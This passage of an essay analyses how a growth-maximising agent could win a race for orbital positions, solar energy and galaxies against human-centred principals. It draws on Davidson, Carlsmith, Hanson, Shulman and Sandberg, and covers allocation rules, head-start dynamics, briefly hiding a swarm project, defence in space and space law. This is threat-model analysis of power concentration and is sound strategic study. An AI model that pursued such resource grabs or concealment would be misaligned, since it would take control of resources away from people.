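Take again the race for ten sites, now orbital positions, in which the growth maximiser starts two years early and each principal can occupy two a year. The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Growth maximiser | Human-centred principal |
|---|---|---|
| A filing is enough to secure a position | 10 | 0 |
| A position goes to whoever occupies it first | 7 | 3 |
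| Two positions reserved for each, six open | 7 | 3 |
| Four reserved for each, two open | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone who applies within three years has equal status | 5 | 5 |
| Five reserved for each | 5 | 5 |

Milestones move the race from the first row to the second. They stop speculators but not a growth maximiser that actually builds, and they can hurt a principal that pauses for two years to consider whether a constellation is safe. Take-or-pay contracts for memory chips can hurt a principal that pauses in the same way.

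The third row shows that a small reserve may not reduce the growth maximiser's lead. The growth maximiser takes four of the six open positions before anybody else arrives, so its lead is still four. A reserve reduces the lead only when it leaves fewer open positions than the growth maximiser can take during its head start. If holdings doubled every year, almost every position would have to be reserved in advance for the latecomer to benefit.

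Equal treatment also depends on who counts as a party. The ITU's plans treat countries alike, so Tonga and India each have a national allotment even though India has more than 10,000 times as many people. The strategy-stealing argument requires shares to be proportional to resources. Human-centred principals with 99% of the world's wealth would get 99% of the reserved positions only if they also controlled 99% of the countries. An auction would match shares to wealth more closely, but it would give nothing to a country with no money yet.

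The rule also has to be adopted before the positions are taken. The 1988 plan was possible because much of the geostationary ring was still open in the bands it covered. A similar plan for the sun-facing planes would be easiest to agree on now, while they hold few data centres and before SpaceX's first large deadline in 2035.

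## Unclaimed resources in space

Satellite operators can consult the ITU's register to see who filed first, but no such register exists for asteroids or for the sunlight that misses the earth. Almost nobody owns any of these resources, so principals who hold 99% of the wealth on earth have no existing share of space to defend. The share they end up with depends on how the first claims work.

### Sunlight that misses the earth

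The second part of Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether a large economy could outgrow all others is the Grabbing New Resources Argument. Davidson argues that a country could overtake the rest by seizing unclaimed resources, such as the high seas and, above all, solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth (about 1 part in 2.2 billion, given the earth's size and distance). Capturing all of the sun's energy could raise output a billionfold, provided raw materials did not run short. A country that took the whole solar system would control more than 99.9% of all resources, and could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

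A Dyson swarm would capture the sun's energy with a large number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Even a swarm that caught a thousandth of the sun's output would receive about two million times as much light as the earth does.

Suppose that countries take space resources in proportion to their output. Two countries have equal land, workers and factories, but one has better technology and produces 90% of their combined output. If both stay on Earth, the follower eventually copies the technology and returns to half. If they divide the solar system 90 to 10 while the lead lasts, the follower can copy everything afterwards and still have only 10%, because Earth, where the two are equal, supplies less than a billionth of the solar system's energy. Even a brief lead in non-rival technology can therefore become a lasting lead in rival resources, if the countries divide those resources during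 that lead. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* extends this worry from single countries to single companies.

Davidson also claims that grabbing unclaimed resources might enlarge a lead. He asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, and leaves the question open. Other countries that foresaw this result might refuse to let the leader take more than 60%, but they might not resist if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

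Davidson gives no formula, but a standard one from the economics of contests makes the question precise. It serves only as an illustration, since nobody knows the right value of r. If one party has a share s of world output and its only rival has the rest, the first party takes a share

s^r / (s^r + (1 − s)^r)

of the new resources. The exponent r measures how strongly the contest favours the larger party. With 60% of output, a party is ahead by 1.5 to 1, and the formula raises that ratio to the power r.

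| r | Party with 51% of output takes | With 60% | With 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 5.4 | 55% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 11.3 | 61% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

A high r does not always help a growth maximiser. If it has 1% of output and r is 2, it takes only 0.01% of the resources against human-centred principals who act as one party. If those principals race as 99 separate groups of equal size, all 100 parties have the same output, so each takes 1% whatever r is. A high r is dangerous when the growth maximiser is the largest party at the start of the race.

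### How a small lead could become a large one

A head start can have the same effect as an r as high as 5.4. Suppose each party sends self-replicating machines into space, and both parties' machines double at the same rate. If they start together, their holdings stay in proportion to what they invested, so r is 1. A party that invests 1.5 times as much as the other needs a lead of 2.6 doublings to take 90% of the resources, and about six to take 99%.

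*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post by Jordan Stone, estimates how fast such a lead might grow. In Stone's plan, machines mine asteroids to build solar collectors, which power more mining. After four years, the collecting area has grown about 80-fold. A rival that noticed a $500 million project only then would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. At that growth rate, a doubling every seven or eight months, a party with 1.5 times its rival's investment and a four-year lead would hold more than 99% of their combined collecting area.

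Panels closer to the sun can also shade those farther out, so owners might race inwards until their panels melted or became too expensive to cool. Whoever owned the panels that could survive closest in might leave little light for anyone else, which would favour the best design over the largest investment. A latecomer that obtained the design could use it too, but only in orbits that were still free.

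Stone thinks a builder might briefly conceal the project, because the panels would be only millimetres thick and could pass as the power supply of an asteroid mine, but he gives this only about a 20% chance of working. He estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but he calls this estimate subjective and bases it partly on an unpublished model.

Readers of the post doubted that anyone would get a four-year lead. One argued that everybody with self-replicating factories would start using them at once, on earth as well as in space, because falling a year behind would be ruinous. Another thought the necessary technology was so far away that developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. Davidson commented that output on earth might grow so much that one party would dominate before space mattered. These are good reasons to doubt winner-takes-all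 grabbing, but proportional grabbing could still make a lead permanent.

### Burning galaxies for speed

Beyond the solar system, a race might also destroy much of what the parties are racing for. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, since it seems hard to enforce property rights against probes travelling near light speed.

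Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, so it founds ten new colonies. Another colony uses the same resources to build faster seeds and founds only five, but its seeds reach untouched oases first. Its descendants can trade growth for speed again, and keep doing so until each colony founds just one successor. In Hanson's model, the colonists at the frontier therefore use nearly everything they find to travel at the highest speed they can sustain.

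This result depends on selection, which requires that values vary among colonists, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier. Hanson (2008) later argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behavior will also depend on how strongly they coordinate politically during a crucial era.

Carlsmith's growth maximiser would behave this way without any selection, because it wants expansion for its own sake. When it reached a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. At half the speed of light, a 1% gain over a billion light-years saves about 20 million years, which would be enough to win every galaxy both parties were heading for. A principal that wants galaxies for people to live in can copy this strategy only by destroying those galaxies, and it can't bargain for a slower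 race with a party that has no reason to slow down.

Carlsmith admitted in the discussion after his talk that he had picked the rival's values to cause the problem, and called this "a little cheat-sy". Perhaps nobody will ever hold such values. But he thinks competition pushes toward them, since a party that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values power as a means to other ends.

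### How much speed does waste buy?

Carl Shulman argues on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that good values would barely slow expansion through space. He imagines a race between Locusts, who care only about expanding quickly, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy lives. Any probe that can build copies of itself at a distant star must carry an enormous amount of data. Instructions to create good lives afterwards might add a billionth to that data, and perhaps a trillionth to the travel time, because data is only a small part of the probe. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days' travel near the speed of light.

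The Eudaimonians would burn galaxies too early in the race, when using up one may win them several others. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies run out and burning gains them less. This works because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies can ever be reached. If resources went on forever in every direction, even a tiny speed penalty would eventually make the Eudaimonians lose nearly everything.

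Hanson agreed in a comment on the post but said that the plan needs "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Copying is still not free for the Eudaimonians, since every galaxy they burn is one they would have liked to use. The size of that loss depends on how much fuel the race requires. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, derives the speed of probes whose owner turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them:

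v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Using half of the resources as energy gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Each further gain in speed is smaller, and at some point dust and radiation would destroy a faster probe.

Below that limit, the richer party can win everywhere. Suppose two parties have 60 and 40 units of resources and each builds probes weighing 20 units. Their values of f are one third and one half, so their probes travel at 94% and 87% of light speed. Over a million light-years, the richer party arrives about 94,000 years earlier at every target. This corresponds to an infinite r in the contest formula, where 51% of the resources is enough to take everything.

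At the speed limit, extra energy no longer makes probes faster. A party can only send more of them, so its chance of arriving first is roughly its share of the probes, and r falls to about 1. Sandberg warns that this kind of gambling could use up any amount of resources. Without it, he finds that expansion needs very little energy compared with what settlers could reach. The mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. If he is right, a growth maximiser gains little by burning galaxies, and Carlsmith's worry applies mainly to parties that have not yet reached the speed limit.

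The poorer party also has options below the limit. It can send fewer and faster probes to a few good targets, which works if the richer party doesn't find out and do the same. It can also gather resources nearby before aiming farther away. In one of Sandberg's examples, a party with 80% of a solar system's resources launches directly at a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the same method, but arrives after 214 by first collecting resources from nearby stars. Only one party can have those stars, even if both know the strategy. Sandberg notes that the richer party made a serious mistake, since it could have claimed them first.

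### Waiting while a rival launches

Christiano accepted that colonising space sooner would give us more resources, but he thought the effect was too small to matter. Astronomical events take billions of years, while our decisions change the starting date by decades.

This is a good answer for a delay that everybody shares. Sandberg puts the greatest distance anyone could reach at 4.71 billion parsecs, about 15.4 billion light-years, and each year of waiting shortens it by about one light-year. If everyone waited 50 years, they would lose about a hundred-millionth of the reachable volume, which seems a small loss if the wait leads to a better decision about how to use the rest.

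Christiano was considering how much there will be to share, but in a race between rivals, the order of arrival determines who gets it. Suppose a human-centred principal thinks for 50 years before launching its probes, while a growth maximiser launches equally fast probes immediately. The growth maximiser reaches every target 50 years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps what it finds, the human-centred principal gets none of the resources it was racing for.

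The loss may be smaller for very distant galaxies. A probe that leaves d years late still arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance in light-years, v₁ is the early probe's speed as a fraction of light speed, and v₂ is the late probe's. Over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for about a year's delay. Fifty parts in a billion would therefore make up for the 50 years, as long as the growth maximiser did not send an improved second wave and neither party had reached the speed limit. Chance also matters more on a long journey. If dust, detours and breakdowns vary arrival times by thousands of years, an early launch of 50 years shifts the odds only slightly.

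Neither effect helps much inside the solar system, where journeys take months or years and holdings might double in less than a year. A party that loses the race there would have little energy to launch anything farther. Christiano's reply therefore covers a shared delay, and perhaps a race for remote galaxies between parties with similar resources, but not the race for the energy that would power those launches.

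Some human-centred principals might never enter the race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that obedient AIs may belong to companies, police forces, militaries and governments, whose mandates may not cover colonising space or whose leaders may oppose it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a rush to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to reflect first and leave less time for safeguards.

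A principal can avoid part of this penalty by launching probes before deciding how to use the resources they claim. Shulman suggests that the owner could instruct the probes to obey later orders sent out behind the frontier, instead of giving them detailed goals at launch. Resources claimed this way would be flexible influence in Christiano's sense. This requires the probes to stay obedient for millions or billions of years, which Shulman considers feasible because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors. The plan doesn't help a principal who is unsure whether to launch at all, for example because nobody could recall the probes if something went wrong.

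### Can the first arrival keep what it takes?

Arriving first is worth much less if a stronger party can take the place afterwards. The same commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in most respects at "perhaps like 80%". On that view, letting growth maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident about this, and he seemed surprised by their certainty.

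The argument for defence begins with invaders' need to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that invaders cannot count on finding equipment at their destination to stop them, so they must carry braking fuel and use more energy at the start to accelerate it. By Sandberg's version of the rocket equation, a ship travelling at 87% of light speed must weigh 3.7 times as much as the load it delivers if it has a perfect engine that emits light, and about 64,000 times as much if it has a fusion engine. The first settlers also have to brake, but they don't face a defender who can use a star's energy against them.

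Sandberg adds that a defender could destroy its resources before an invader captured them, so an invader who wanted only resources would lose by attacking. This threat is less credible from a human-centred principal, which would have to destroy the homes of the people it wants to protect. An attacker that only wants to eliminate a competitor doesn't need to capture anything and can use missiles, which don't need to brake. Distance protects defenders much less around the earth, where a missile might arrive within hours. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay on conflict in a fully colonised universe, opens with a warning that its author is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

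The commenter also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could cause it, holding a galaxy securely would require policing everywhere else.

Even if defence has the advantage, it protects whoever arrives first, whatever they value. Robert Wiblin concludes that mature civilisations will probably keep the galaxies they are first to settle, which makes decisions in the near future unusually important. If so, human-centred principals would probably keep whatever they settle first, but would struggle to take anything that others had already settled.

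### Agreements made before the race

Rivals could divide space before any of them set out. Sandberg argues that they would have to agree on ground rules early, because nobody can enforce an agreement among settlers who have lost contact. He also warns that a bad start could waste resources. If most of their value lies in using them in the far future, spending them too soon could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰.

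Weaker parties also have more bargaining power early on. Stone imagines two superpowers, only one of which can expand to other stars. He doubts that the weaker one could obtain half the galaxy by threatening a war that would destroy both, since the threat would not be convincing and leaders who didn't want to be deposed would not make it. The weaker superpower would do better to bargain while the stronger one still needed something from it, such as chips or access to its factories.

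A growth maximiser that values speed itself would gain nothing from an agreement to go slowly, so a majority would have to restrain it by law. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with such values, and limits on colonisation, growth and military power. He finds these measures frightening, because a government strong enough to enforce them could become oppressive or prevent all further change. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require much restraint of this kind.

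### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means, but leaves every country free to explore and use space. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so many lawyers conclude that a company cannot own an asteroid either.

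The treaty does not specify who owns material removed from an asteroid. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics answer that a company that mines an asteroid until nothing is left has in effect appropriated it.

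Together, these rules prevent anyone from claiming a thousand asteroids with a document, as Tonga tried to do with orbital positions. Because they don't stop anyone from mining that many, the material goes to whoever mines it first.

The treaty has no rule for dividing sunlight. Stone's post describes seizing power with a Dyson swarm as completely legal today, and notes that NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the sun without legal trouble. One small probe is a weak precedent for a swarm that shades everybody else's panels. The treaty requires countries to show due regard for one another's interests and to consult before they cause harmful interference, but consultation doesn't give a country whose sunlight would be blocked a veto.

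The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, go further on mining. They are not legally binding. More than 50 countries have signed them, not including China or Russia. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones around operations, where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone should be no larger than the operation requires and end when the operation does, and signatories should respect everyone's right of access.

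A safety zone is therefore temporary only if the operation ends. A growth maximiser that never stopped mining could keep its zone indefinitely without claiming to own the ground. This could matter first near the moon's poles, where only a few small areas have both nearby ice and almost constant sunlight.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing them when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and none has launched its own astronauts.

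In *Space governance*, Fin Moorhouse (2022) says international rules are lagging as private interest in space grows, but also warns against locking in decisions too early. A limit on how much anyone may take before an agreed date would leave time to decide how to divide the resources, without letting the fastest party decide alone. But even if countries added such a limit to the Outer Space Treaty, any of them could leave with a year's notice. Stone estimates that a full swarm would take at least 20 years to build, so a government that expected to win the race could leave the treaty long before its collectors were finished.
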